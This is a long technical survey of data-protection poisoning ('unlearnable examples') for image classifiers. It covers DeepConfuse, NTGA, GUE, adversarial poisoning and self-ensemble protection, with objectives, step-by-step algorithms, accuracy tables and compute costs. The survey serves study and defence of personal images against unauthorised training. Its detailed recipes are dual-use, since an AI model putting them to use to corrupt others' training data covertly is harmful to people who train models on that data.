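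The method can also be adapted for a site whose users keep uploading pictures. If the protector treats the lengths in the denominator as constants, the objective becomes a sum with one term per image, so each perturbation can be optimised separately. When only 10% of CIFAR-10 was used for the surrogate and the target gradient, separately optimised perturbations reduced accuracy to 36.42%, and jointly optimised ones reduced it to 44.09%. With 5% of the data, or 2,500 images, accuracy was 59.59% with separate optimisation and 74.64% with joint optimisation. A large platform could easily supply enough images, but a single user probably couldn't.

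Faces were harder to protect. Fowl and colleagues trained a recogniser on perturbed photos of 8,806 celebrities and tested it on 1,000 other people. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the recogniser identified the right person 85.54% of the time, compared with 91.02% after clean training. The researchers optimised these perturbations from one starting point for 50 steps, so the full procedure might have done somewhat better.

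### A formula in place of the trained network

Yuan and Wu avoid simulating training. Their neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA) uses a mathematical result about very wide networks. As a network's layers grow towards infinite width, its training by gradient descent follows a formula that doesn't involve the individual weights.

The formula uses a similarity score for each pair of images, the neural tangent kernel. Two images score highly if a weight update that changes the network's output for one also changes its output for the other. In an infinitely wide network these scores stay constant throughout training. After training time $t$ at learning rate η, the average prediction of such networks on clean validation images is

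$$\bar f = K_{mn}\,K_{nn}^{-1}\,\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\big)\,Y_n$$

Here $K_{nn}$ contains the similarities among the $n$ perturbed training images, $K_{mn}$ those between the $m$ clean validation images and the training images, and $Y_n$ the labels. The last bracket grows from zero towards one as training proceeds.

Suppose the only training image has label 1, and its similarity is 1 to itself and 0.8 to a clean image of the same class. After long training, the formula gives 1 for the training image and 0.8 for the clean one. If the protector changes the training image so that its similarity to the clean image drops to 0.1 and its similarity to itself stays at 1, the prediction for the clean image drops to 0.1. The prediction for the training image is still 1, so the trainer sees a perfect fit in both cases.

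Since the trained model is now an explicit function of the pixels, the two-level problem becomes a one-level one. Yuan and Wu set aside 15% of the training images as clean validation data and perturb the rest by projected gradient ascent on the validation loss, for which ten steps are enough.

The protector has to choose the training time $t$. Setting $t=\infty$ does the most damage in the long run, but trainers usually stop much earlier. In Yuan and Wu's test on a convolutional network, clean accuracy was 65.59% with perturbations made for infinite time and 40.52% with perturbations made for $t=8$. They suggest plotting the test curve predicted by the formula to see when a trainer would probably stop, which does not require access to the trainer's network.

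The other difficulty is the size of the similarity tables, because the work of inverting $K_{nn}$ grows roughly with the cube of the number of images. Yuan and Wu therefore divide CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and solve each block separately, which cuts the inversion work by a factor of about 110. With these blocks, the method takes five hours.

Smaller blocks make NTGA faster but much less effective. In a test with a fully connected surrogate, blocks of 4,000 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 39.68%, blocks of 100 reduced it to 80.34%, and blocks of one left it almost undamaged at 89.78%. Fowl and colleagues lost nothing by optimising each image separately because their target gradient already summarises the whole clean dataset. With a block of one, NTGA predicts the behaviour of a network trained on a single picture, which is very different from the network the trainer will build.

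With a convolutional surrogate and the best setting of $t$, NTGA reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.92% to 33.29%, compared with 41.10% for DeepConfuse in Yuan and Wu's own run. Both methods did badly on the two ImageNet classes, where ResNet-18 still reached 76.40% accuracy after training on NTGA's images and 92.80% after training on DeepConfuse's.

Five years later, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, ranked DeepConfuse, error-minimising noise and two more recent methods above NTGA. NTGA's most lasting contribution is the idea of replacing a single surrogate with a formula for a whole family of networks.

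### Two-level solvers since 2024

Many methods described as two-level actually alternate two minimisations. Error-minimising noise is the usual case, since updates to the surrogate and to the noise both lower the loss on the perturbed images. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) gives this as the standard objective. The surrogate and the noise develop together, but the objective doesn't include clean images, so it leaves out the outer level. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, make the same distinction for their own method, BAIT, which looks several training steps ahead on a copy of the surrogate.

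Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, return to the original objective. As in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), they treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which the protector moves first and the other player responds. They prove that the protector has a best move if the network's weights stay within fixed limits and the losses are continuous, but the proof doesn't show how to find it.

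GUE uses a noise generator like DeepConfuse's but needs only first derivatives. Each round, it copies the surrogate and trains the copy for ten more steps on the perturbed images. The difference between the surrogate's loss and the copy's loss shows how far the surrogate is from being fully trained on the current noise. GUE then updates the surrogate to raise its loss on clean images and shrink this gap, and updates the generator to shrink the gap. The generator therefore learns to produce noise that a classifier can fit well while failing on clean images.

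Liu and colleagues also found that plain cross-entropy works poorly as the outer-level loss. The protector maximises this loss, which has no upper limit. In their runs, its gradient diverged and was about a hundred times larger than with their replacement, and capping the gradient didn't make training converge. Their replacement raises the probability of the least likely wrong class. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum when each of the nine wrong classes has a probability of one ninth and the correct class has none. DeepConfuse also maximises the unbounded cross-entropy loss, which may account for some of its instability.

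On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, GUE reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 13.25%. Accuracy stayed low through all 100 epochs. With the other methods tested, it peaked early in training, so a trainer who stopped at that point would have kept a better model. A generator trained on 60% of the images and then used to perturb the whole set still reduced accuracy to about 20%, so new uploads need only one pass through the generator.

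Liao and colleagues reused this set-up in 2026 with their own solver. Their 42.33% on ResNet-18 is much weaker than GUE's 13.25%, even though they allowed changes of 25/255, three times the usual budget. They chose that budget because most of the two-level solvers failed to find effective perturbations below it. The solver that GUE uses reached only 48.09% in their tests. Their surrogate was a three-layer convolutional network, whereas Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as both the surrogate and the test network. The GUE solver did better on the small network itself, at 26.34%, so part of the gap probably comes from transferring the noise to a different network. The rest may come from solver settings, which is itself a weakness because a protector can't tune them against an unknown trainer.

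### One method, several scores

The older methods are hard to rank because their published scores vary so much. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

| Method | Tested by | Trainer's network | Clean training images | Perturbed training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | Feng and colleagues | Five-layer convolutional | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| DeepConfuse | Yuan and Wu | Small convolutional | 78.12% | 44.84% |
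| DeepConfuse | Yuan and Wu | ResNet-18 | 91.92% | 41.10% |
| DeepConfuse | Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 92.36% | 22.74% |
| Gradient alignment | Fowl and colleagues, surrogate's training routine | ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 36.83% |
| Gradient alignment | Fowl and colleagues, independent routine | ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 55.34% |

On MNIST, Yuan and Wu's run of DeepConfuse left a convolutional network with 46.21% accuracy, compared with 0.25% for Feng and colleagues. Each group made its own noise and its own test network, so either could explain the difference. Yuan and Wu also stopped training early and used a different loss for the small network.

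The two gradient-alignment rows are more informative, because the architecture, the budget and the method of making the noise are the same. In the first, the trainer used the routine that had trained the surrogate, which lowers the learning rate in sudden drops. In the second, the trainer used a popular public CIFAR-10 codebase, which lowers it smoothly. That change raised accuracy by 18.5 points. However, Fowl and colleagues report two different accuracies for each routine, 36.83% and 44.82% for the first and 55.34% and 46.66% for the second, without explaining the differences.

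A clean-accuracy score depends on both the noise and the training routine, so a ten-point difference between methods in different papers may come entirely from the routine. Image owners don't control the routine, so the independent test is a better guide to the results they would get, and testing with several routines would be better still.

### Where the approximations can fail

DeepConfuse and gradient alignment use different algorithms but have similar objectives. To first order, one training step on perturbed images changes the clean loss by −α times the inner product of the clean gradient and the perturbed gradient. DeepConfuse raises the clean loss after such a step, which amounts to making the inner product negative. It does this at hundreds of points along many training runs, whereas gradient alignment does it only at the end of one clean training run. The trainer starts from random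 weights and may never come near the surrogate's final weights. The first-order argument therefore does not guarantee that gradient alignment's perturbations will work, though they did in Fowl and colleagues' tests.

Looking only one step ahead introduces error. Liao and colleagues measured this error on linear regression problems for which they could compute the true inverse Hessian. Replacing it with the identity, as one-step methods do, gave a relative error of 17% with 10 weights and 49% with 500, even with the best scaling. Neural networks have millions of weights and less regular loss surfaces. A perturbation that does damage at the next update may have little effect by the end of training, and in DeepConfuse this shows up only indirectly, when the next surrogate is trained.

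NTGA has no such horizon, but it assumes that the similarities between images stay fixed during training. This holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks. The finite networks people train can change their internal representation of the images as they learn. The formula also doesn't predict when a trainer will stop.

GUE checks whether its surrogate has finished training by running ten more steps. A surrogate on a plateau would pass this test even if longer training would have led to a much better solution for the trainer.

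All four methods also use the protector's own clean images to estimate how well the trainer's model will perform on other people's images. DeepConfuse and GUE use the originals of the images they perturb, so their outer objective doesn't measure whether the damage extends to new images.

The computation devoted to the inner problem hasn't given these methods a clear advantage. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, adversarial poisoning, which skips that problem, reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 20.28%, slightly lower than DeepConfuse's 22.74%. GUE beat both, but error-minimising noise reduced accuracy to 10.16%.

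## How does attacking a fixed, already trained surrogate replace the two-level problem?

Adversarial poisoning, which Fowl and colleagues published in June 2021 in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, drops the trainer's half of the problem altogether. The protector trains one surrogate on clean images, freezes it, and turns every training image into an adversarial example against it. In the objective, θ*, the surrogate's finished weights, takes the place of θ(δ), the trainer's:

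$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i)$$

Since θ* doesn't depend on the noise, the protector doesn't have to differentiate through a training run or invert a Hessian. The sum also splits into $n$ separate problems, one per image, which the protector can solve in any order or in parallel.

After this simplification, the formula no longer includes the trainer's network or any clean image. In the earlier two-point example, it did not distinguish a harmful perturbation from a harmless one, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

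### The algorithm

1. Train the surrogate on clean, labelled images. For CIFAR-10 this is a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs. Save its weights and never update them again.
2. Take one training image and give it a random starting perturbation within the budget.
3. Apply a random crop or flip to the perturbed image, pass it through the surrogate and compute the loss. These operations are differentiable, so the gradient passes back through them to the original pixels.
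4. Take one PGD step, which ends by clipping the total change to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image has had 250 steps.
6. Publish the image with its true label.

As in gradient alignment, the augmentation in step 3 keeps the noise from depending on exact pixel positions.

The surrogate is already confident about the images it trained on, so the gradient is tiny at the start of the attack. Gradient alignment needed a special loss to get round this, but PGD doesn't because it uses only the gradient's sign.

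Each step takes about as much compute as one pass through the data, so 250 steps take roughly as much as 250 epochs of ordinary training. Taking 250 exact steps on the two-level objective would require 250 complete training runs. The published procedure runs the 250 steps eight times, for a total of about 2,000 epochs. Training the surrogate accounts for only about 2% of the compute.

### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

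The objective above is untargeted, since it raises the loss for the correct label without regard to which wrong label gains. Fowl and colleagues also give a class-targeted version:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i))$$

Here $g$ is a permutation of the labels, a fixed rule that maps each class to a different one. The noise makes the surrogate classify an image of class $y$ as $g(y)$, but the protector publishes the image with its original label $y$. One later method shifts the CIFAR-10 classes by five places, so the protector pushes every cat picture towards "ship" and every ship picture towards "cat".

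The choice of objective matters much more on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, than on a ten-class dataset, where an untargeted attack can already do a lot of damage. A network trained on clean ImageNet reached 66.56% accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, untargeted noise in the training data reduced this to 36.63%, and class-targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. The untargeted result is about the same as gradient alignment's 37.58%, so on ImageNet the gain over earlier work came from targeting.

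The gradients suggest why. Let $z_j$ be the surrogate's score for class $j$ and $p_j$ the probability it assigns to that class. The untargeted attack moves the image in the direction

$$\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y)$$

The untargeted attack pushes an image towards each wrong class in proportion to the probability the surrogate already gives that class. If the surrogate gives a photo 90% for "tabby", 9% for "tiger cat" and 1% for "fire engine", the push towards "tiger cat" is nine times as strong as the push towards "fire engine", and it grows as the probability of "tiger cat" rises. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so many images have a wrong class that closely resembles the right one. The attack can therefore raise the loss a great deal by changing the surrogate's prediction from one terrier breed to another, and it may push two photos of the same breed towards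 different classes.

The targeted attack starts with a direction close to $\nabla_x z_{g(y)}-\nabla_x z_y$, whichever class the surrogate scored second-highest. All the images of one class move towards the same other class, usually an unrelated one. Similarly, in the two-point example, both shifts that moved the points in the same direction did more damage than those that moved them in opposite directions. This argument about the direction of the noise doesn't prove that a new network will learn the wrong thing.

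Fowl and colleagues also found untargeted noise unstable. The gradient may again explain this, since small differences between surrogates could change which neighbouring class the noise pushes an image towards. Fowl and colleagues released a perturbed copy of ImageNet, called ImageNet-P, so that other researchers could test the protection.

### How much damage it does

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Fowl and colleagues compared their class-targeted noise with the main alternatives of the time. All figures are the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18.

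| Training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% |

Adversarial poisoning beat both DeepConfuse and gradient alignment, even though, unlike them, it doesn't try to account for how the trainer's weights will change.

An accuracy of 6.25% is below the 10% that guessing would give, but it is debatable whether this protects the data better. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) argue in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that it doesn't, because a network that scores below chance has learned to tell the classes apart but gives them the wrong names. If it regularly calls ships cats, a trainer with a few clean labelled images could notice the pattern and swap the names back. Liu, Chen and Zhang therefore treat 10%, the accuracy of a network that has learned nothing,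 as the ideal result.

How well such a swap would work depends on how consistent the errors are. In *Self-Ensemble Protection*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that a network trained on a related kind of class-targeted noise tended to put clean images in the class paired with their own. It also put images from many classes into one dominant class, which could change during training. Swapping class names would correct the first kind of error but not the second.

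Running more PGD steps lowers accuracy considerably. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell to 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. The later steps mainly refine which pixels go up and which go down, because a pixel can reach the limit on its change within a few steps.

Two other well-known ways to fool a trained network gave weaker protection than PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole budget in a single step, so it cannot correct its direction. Carlini and Wagner's attack replaces the usual loss with the gap between the scores of the two leading classes.

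Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, tested the link between fooling a network and spoiling its training more directly. One of their attacks, which wasn't bound by the 8/255 limit, combined colour changes, small spatial distortions and additive noise. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassified all the resulting images, but a new ResNet-18 trained on those images still reached 80% clean accuracy. Images that fool a finished network can still be good training data, so the protector can't determine from the fixed-surrogate objective alone whether they will spoil training.

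The same tests also show that final accuracy can make the method look more protective than it is. With the testers' own version of the 250-step noise, ResNet-18 ended training at 8.15% accuracy, but a trainer who stopped after epoch 8 would have kept a model with 57.3%. The trainer would need clean test images to know when to stop. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out perturbed images mostly stays close to training accuracy, so a trainer with only scraped data would see no reason to stop early.

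### Why an earlier test found the opposite

In January 2021, five months before adversarial poisoning appeared, Huang and colleagues tried almost the same method and concluded that it didn't work. They used 20 steps of PGD against a pre-trained ResNet-18 to give each CIFAR-10 image its own error-maximising noise within 8/255, then trained a new network on the altered images. The new network learned almost as well as it would have from clean images.

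They found this unsurprising. Neural networks are known to tolerate small perturbations in their training data, and noise that differs for every image has no obvious link to the label that a network could learn instead of the picture. They also reasoned that a network learns more from images with a high loss, which would make error-maximising noise the wrong approach.

When they used one error-maximising pattern for each class, the noise was linked to the label, and it worked better. Clean accuracy still peaked at about 50% during training, so they called this form only partially effective.

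The usual explanation for the disagreement is the number of steps. Liu, Chen and Zhang report that 20 steps fail and 250 succeed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since class-targeted PGD left ResNet-18 at 61.84% accuracy with 10 steps, 11.59% with 100 and 8.15% with 250. However, they made the 10-step and 100-step noise with a ResNet-50 and the 250-step noise with a ResNet-18, so the last result isn't directly comparable with the other two.

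The step count is probably only part of the answer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ran the attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and class targets, 10 steps reduced accuracy to 25.27%, so a short attack can do serious damage. Fowl and colleagues' own figure of 16.53% at 50 steps also suggests that the effect appears long before 250 steps.

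Huang and colleagues' attack was untargeted as well as short. The version that gave 6.25% was class-targeted, and targeting supplies the link between noise and label that they thought sample-wise noise lacked. Each cat picture gets its own pattern, but all the patterns push towards the same wrong class. Untargeted noise gives a much weaker link, and Fowl and colleagues found it unstable. Neither of the later papers reran Huang and colleagues' attack and changed one setting at a time, so the exact contribution of each difference is unknown. The original finding holds for the noise they made, but not for sample-wise error-maximising noise in general.

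### Using the surrogate's training history

A finished surrogate represents only the end of one training run, while the trainer's network will pass through many intermediate states. Chen and colleagues' Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP) captures some of this process by using a series of checkpoints as the surrogate. These are copies of a single network saved at intervals while it trains on clean images. The protector looks for perturbed images that the network would misclassify at every checkpoint.

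Attackers often combine several networks to make adversarial examples that fool more models, but this only helps if the networks' gradients differ. Chen and colleagues measured the angles between the image gradients of five checkpoints of one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The gradients were close to perpendicular, about as different as those of five separate architectures, although earlier research had described checkpoints of one network as similar to each other. The protector therefore gets the variety of an ensemble by training only one network.

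The full method runs as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-18 on clean images for 120 epochs and save a copy every eight epochs, 15 in all.
2. For every copy and every class, compute the average of the network's last-layer features, the internal numbers from which it calculates its final scores.
3. For a given image, calculate from every copy the pixel changes that would bring its features closer to the average of the target class. Average the 15 results.
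4. Rehearse 15 small updates on a trial version of the image, each based on one randomly chosen copy and corrected by the average from step 3. This evens out the differences between copies.
5. Move the real image in the direction the rehearsal found and clip it to the budget. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 30 rounds.

Step 3 replaces the loss on the target label with a distance between features. If $h_k$ gives the features from checkpoint $k$, and $\bar h_k(g(y))$ is the average for the target class, the noise minimises

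$$\sum_{k}\big\|h_k(x+\delta)-\bar h_k(g(y))\big\|^2$$

With noise limited to 8/255, SEP reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 4.73%, slightly below the 6.25% from adversarial poisoning. Those accuracies were too low to show much difference between the methods, so Chen and colleagues got a clearer comparison by limiting the noise to 2/255 and giving each method about the same amount of computation.

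| Method (2/255) | Surrogate training | Passes over the images to make the noise | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning | 40 epochs | 1,000 | 41.35% |
| Checkpoints only | 120 epochs | 900 | 19.92% |
| Checkpoints and feature averages | 120 epochs | 900 | 16.91% |
| Full SEP | 120 epochs | 900 | 14.68% |
| 30 separately trained networks | 3,600 epochs | 900 | 16.32% |

Replacing the single surrogate with checkpoints from different stages of training halved the remaining accuracy and accounted for most of the gain. The feature averages and rehearsal steps gave smaller gains. Saving more than about 30 checkpoints did not help further. The ensemble of separate networks took 30 times as much training and did slightly better than plain checkpoints but slightly worse than the full method.

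These results partly answer the objection that adversarial poisoning ignores training. But the checkpoints come from training on clean data, whereas the trainer's network will learn from perturbed images and so may pass through quite different states. SEP covers more of the possible states than a single finished network does, but like adversarial poisoning, it never simulates the trainer.

### Newer measurements

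The figures so far date from 2021 and 2022. Two groups measured the methods again in 2026, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a ResNet-18. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained for 200 epochs with a high starting learning rate, while Liu, Chen and Zhang trained for 100 epochs with a lower one.

| Measured by | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning | SEP |
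|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | 94.56% | 19.85% | 6.25% | – |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2022 | – | 32.83% | 8.15% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 94.56% | – | – | 4.73% |
| Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026, random crops and flips | 91.45% | 24.82% | 19.11% | 8.94% |
| Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026, no augmentation | 83.93% | 21.43% | 35.90% | 28.43% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | – |

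Adversarial poisoning still works in the newer tests, but the trained models are 1.8 to 5.7 times as accurate as Fowl and colleagues reported, depending on the training routine. Its ranking against error-minimising noise also depends on the routine. It beats error-minimising noise in every test except the one without augmentation, where it does worse. Error-minimising noise also came out ahead in the comparison that Liu, Wang and Gao published with their GUE method in 2024.

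Zhu and colleagues also tested newer methods. The strongest was their own, which reduced accuracy to 9.95%. Adversarial poisoning, now five years old, came within about 1.5 percentage points of that.

It is expensive, however. Liu, Chen and Zhang timed how long each method took to perturb CIFAR-10.

| Method | Time | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate (their own method) | 40.53 s | Under a minute |
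| Error-minimising noise | 1,650 s | Half an hour |
| SEP | 26,780 s | 7.4 hours |
| Adversarial poisoning | 40,140 s | 11 hours |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 54,460 s | 15 hours |

Most of the difference in computation comes from the 250-step attack and its repetitions. The error-minimising method takes 20 steps at a time and stops when the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images falls below 1%. Huang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 60% as much computation as an ordinary training run.

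Timings also vary between laboratories. Zhu and colleagues report that their method takes 3.6 hours, about one and a half times as long as error-minimising noise. That implies about 2.4 hours for the latter, five times what Liu, Chen and Zhang measured. Hardware and settings differ, so only the ratios within one table are useful for comparison. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's table, adversarial poisoning takes 24 times as long as error-minimising noise and almost 1,000 times as long as the linear surrogate.

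The linear surrogate is a single-layer classifier that multiplies the pixel values by weights and adds them up. Its noise is meant to remove as much information about the class as possible from the picture itself, and to add a signal that a linear classifier can match to the correct label. This noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.87%, compared with 19.11% for adversarial poisoning under the same training routine. The method is closer to error-minimising than error-maximising noise, because it makes the label easier to predict. It shows that a protector can get comparable results on CIFAR-10 without a deep surrogate, so the 11 hours would have to be justified in some other way, such as by better resistance to countermeasures.

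A protector can reduce the computation needed for adversarial poisoning by using fewer steps. In Fowl and colleagues' test, fifty steps took a fifth of the computation and still lowered the trained model's accuracy to 16.53%, below their figure for error-minimising noise.

### What the protector must have

The protector needs a good model trained on clean data, and Fowl and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a limitation. To train one, the protector needs enough clean, correctly labelled images from the classes it wants to protect. A large platform has them, but someone with a few dozen holiday photos would have to use a surrogate that somebody else trained on similar images.

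Huang and colleagues tried a version of this with error-minimising noise. They made the noise with a small set of celebrity faces and used it to protect 50 people from a different collection, in a training set that also held more than 10,000 unprotected people. A recogniser trained on this set identified the 50 correctly 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. Noise made with a stand-in dataset can therefore work, but this test doesn't show that adversarial poisoning would do as well, because adversarial poisoning depends on a surrogate that already recognises the classes.

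The protector also has to know which labels the trainer will use. Class-targeted noise on a cat picture works because the trainer labels the picture "cat". If the trainer sorts the same pictures by owner or location, the pairing of classes no longer matches the labels. These experiments did not include that case. A protector who adds pictures over time should keep the same permutation, since the noise would be less consistent if images of one class were pushed towards different target classes.

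The protector needs computing power in proportion to the number and size of its images. By Liu, Chen and Zhang's timing, each CIFAR-10 image takes 0.8 seconds. At that rate, a collection of 12 million images, like the one scraped from Cara, would take about 111 days on one graphics processor if every picture were 32 pixels wide. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for training, has 49 times as many pixels. The work divides easily between machines because each image is a separate problem. A person with 50 photos would need only minutes of computation and would find it harder to get a suitable surrogate.

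## Why does a model that fits the perturbed images fail on clean ones?

Adversarial poisoning makes a network fail even on the clean versions of its own training pictures. This doesn't look like ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training pictures and then does badly on new ones. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, and it classified 99.99% of them correctly. On the same pictures without the perturbation, its accuracy was 6.16%, close to the 6.25% it reached on test pictures. Four other architectures behaved the same way, with at least 99.94% on the perturbed copies and between 6% and 11% on the originals.

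Clean images behave like adversarial examples for the network trained on perturbed images, as the perturbed images did for the surrogate. The network fits its training data, so the noise doesn't work by blocking training. Random noise with the same limit leaves accuracy above 90%, so the size of the change doesn't explain the failure either.

### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues build their explanation on a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature here is any pattern in a picture that helps to predict its class, whether or not people notice it. Ilyas and colleagues found that some features are brittle, meaning that a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

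On this view, an attack that makes the surrogate classify a dog picture as a cat works by adding faint features that real cat pictures also have. The protector publishes the picture under the label "dog", and a new network trained on it learns to associate those features with dogs. A clean cat photo has the same features, so the network classifies it as a dog.

If this is right, the network's mistakes should follow the pairs of classes the protector chose. Fowl and colleagues tested this with class-targeted noise. The new network confused exactly the classes that the attack had paired, although it was trained separately from the surrogate. Chen and colleagues found that many classes can also collapse into one dominant class, so the pairing doesn't account for every error.

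Fowl and colleagues then kept the perturbed pictures but changed their labels. They gave each picture the class that the surrogate assigned to it after the attack, so a dog picture that the surrogate now classified as a cat was labelled a cat. These labels look wrong to a person, but training with them raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures from 6.25% to 78.98%. Using the surrogate's full list of class probabilities as the label raised it to 75.69%.

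The 6.25% baseline comes from untargeted noise (class-targeted noise gave 7.25%). Untargeted noise makes the relabelling test more informative because it can push two dog pictures towards different classes, so the new labels regroup the pictures. With class-targeted noise, all the dog pictures would move to the same new label, and relabelling would only rename the classes. Accuracy after relabelling is still about 16 points below the 94.56% from clean training, perhaps because a picture labelled "cat" still visibly shows a dog. The trainer can't easily repair the data by relabelling, since that requires the surrogate's predictions.

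Labels from a trained network might be informative on their own, because they show where that network draws the boundaries between classes. To test this, Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 surrogate to label SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, and trained new networks on the result. ResNet-18 reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the labels carry some information, but it is far below the 78.98% reached with relabelled perturbed pictures. Most of the gain from relabelling must therefore come from the perturbed pictures.

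In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image towards the class three places along the list, which meant aeroplanes towards "cat", cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". They relabelled the images to match and then deleted every picture of a cat. The network trained on the rest could still recognise ordinary cat photos, although the only training pictures labelled "cat" showed aeroplanes.

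Only the cat pictures were labelled "frog", so deleting them removed every example of that label. The network failed on clean frog photos and tended to call them trucks, which was the label on the perturbed frog pictures. It had therefore learned to associate both the natural features of frogs and the added features of trucks with the label "truck".

### A worked example

A small classifier shows how faint features can outweigh an obvious one. Suppose each image belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has one strong feature with the value 0.5y and 3,072 weak features, each with the value 0.02y. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum of these features.

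The trainer sets each weight to the average of y times that feature over the training pictures. On clean data, this gives a weight of 0.5 for the strong feature and 0.02 for each weak one. The margin is y times the classifier's total, and it is positive when the answer is right. For a clean picture it is

$$0.5\times0.5 + 3{,}072\times0.02\times0.02 = 0.25+1.229 = 1.479$$

Each weak feature contributes only 0.0004, but together they make up 83% of the margin.

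Now the protector shifts every feature by −εy, a small step towards the other class, and keeps the labels. The trainer's weights become 0.5 − ε and 0.02 − ε, and the margin on clean pictures becomes

$$0.5(0.5-\varepsilon)+3{,}072\times0.02\,(0.02-\varepsilon) = 1.479-61.94\,\varepsilon$$

The margin on the perturbed images is (0.5 − ε)² + 3,072(0.02 − ε)². This is a sum of squares, so the classifier fits its training data at every budget in the table.

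| ε | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Margin on perturbed pictures | Margin on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0200 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 4/255 | 0.484 | 0.0043 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 6.1/255 | 0.476 | −0.0039 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 8/255 | 0.469 | −0.0114 | 0.62 | −0.46 |

With a perturbation size of 8/255, the strong feature hardly changes and still contributes +0.23 on a clean picture. The weak features change sign in the training data, so their learned weights also change sign, and they contribute −0.70 on a clean picture. This outweighs the strong feature, so the classifier gets every clean picture wrong, although it gets every training picture right.

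Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing here, because its shifts have no connection with y. They average out over many pictures, and the weights stay close to their clean values. A shift in the same direction for both classes would also cancel out. Fowl and colleagues suggest a similar reason why untargeted noise is weaker on ImageNet. They found that it can push pictures from many classes into a few wrong ones. The added features then don't help tell the training classes apart, so the network may ignore them.

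### When the surrogate's answer is also the exact one

In this example the adversarial example made on a fixed surrogate solves the two-level problem exactly. Write μ for the weights the surrogate learns from clean data, which are also the feature values of a clean picture with y = +1. If the trainer learns the weights w(δ) from perturbed pictures, the margin on clean pictures is

$$\mu\cdot w(\delta) = \mu\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i(x_i+\delta_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\mu\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)$$

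The left side is the trained classifier's margin on clean pictures, which the protector wants to lower. The right side is the surrogate's average margin on the perturbed pictures, which the protector can compute without simulating any training. The two are equal for every choice of perturbations, so the noise that lowers the surrogate's margin most also lowers the trained classifier's clean margin most. Since all the surrogate's weights are positive, that noise is −εy on every feature.

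The equality depends on several assumptions:

- The trainer's weights are a plain average over the pictures. This is also the direction of the first step of gradient descent from zero weights. In the earlier two-point example the trainer used least squares instead, and the equality failed.
- The trainer uses the weak features. A trainer who kept only the strong one would still fit the perturbed data and would classify every clean picture correctly.
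- The surrogate and the trainer rely on the same features. This often fails for very different networks. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer fully connected network on noise made with a ResNet-18, and it reached 55.78%, against 56.15% on clean data.
- The protector can shift every feature separately, and alters every picture.
- All pictures in a class are identical. With varied pictures, the noise that lowers the average margin most need not be the noise that raises the cross-entropy loss most.

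A deep network satisfies none of these conditions exactly, so the example shows that the method can be correct in principle but not how accurate it is in practice.

One of Fowl and colleagues' experiments does match the example's prediction about features. They made the noise with an adversarially trained surrogate, and a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images kept 81.79% accuracy. In the example, a surrogate trained to withstand shifts of 8/255 would not use the weak features, because shifts of that size can reverse them. Its adversarial examples would change only the strong feature and leave the trainer's model a clean margin of 1.46.

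### Error-minimising noise needs another explanation

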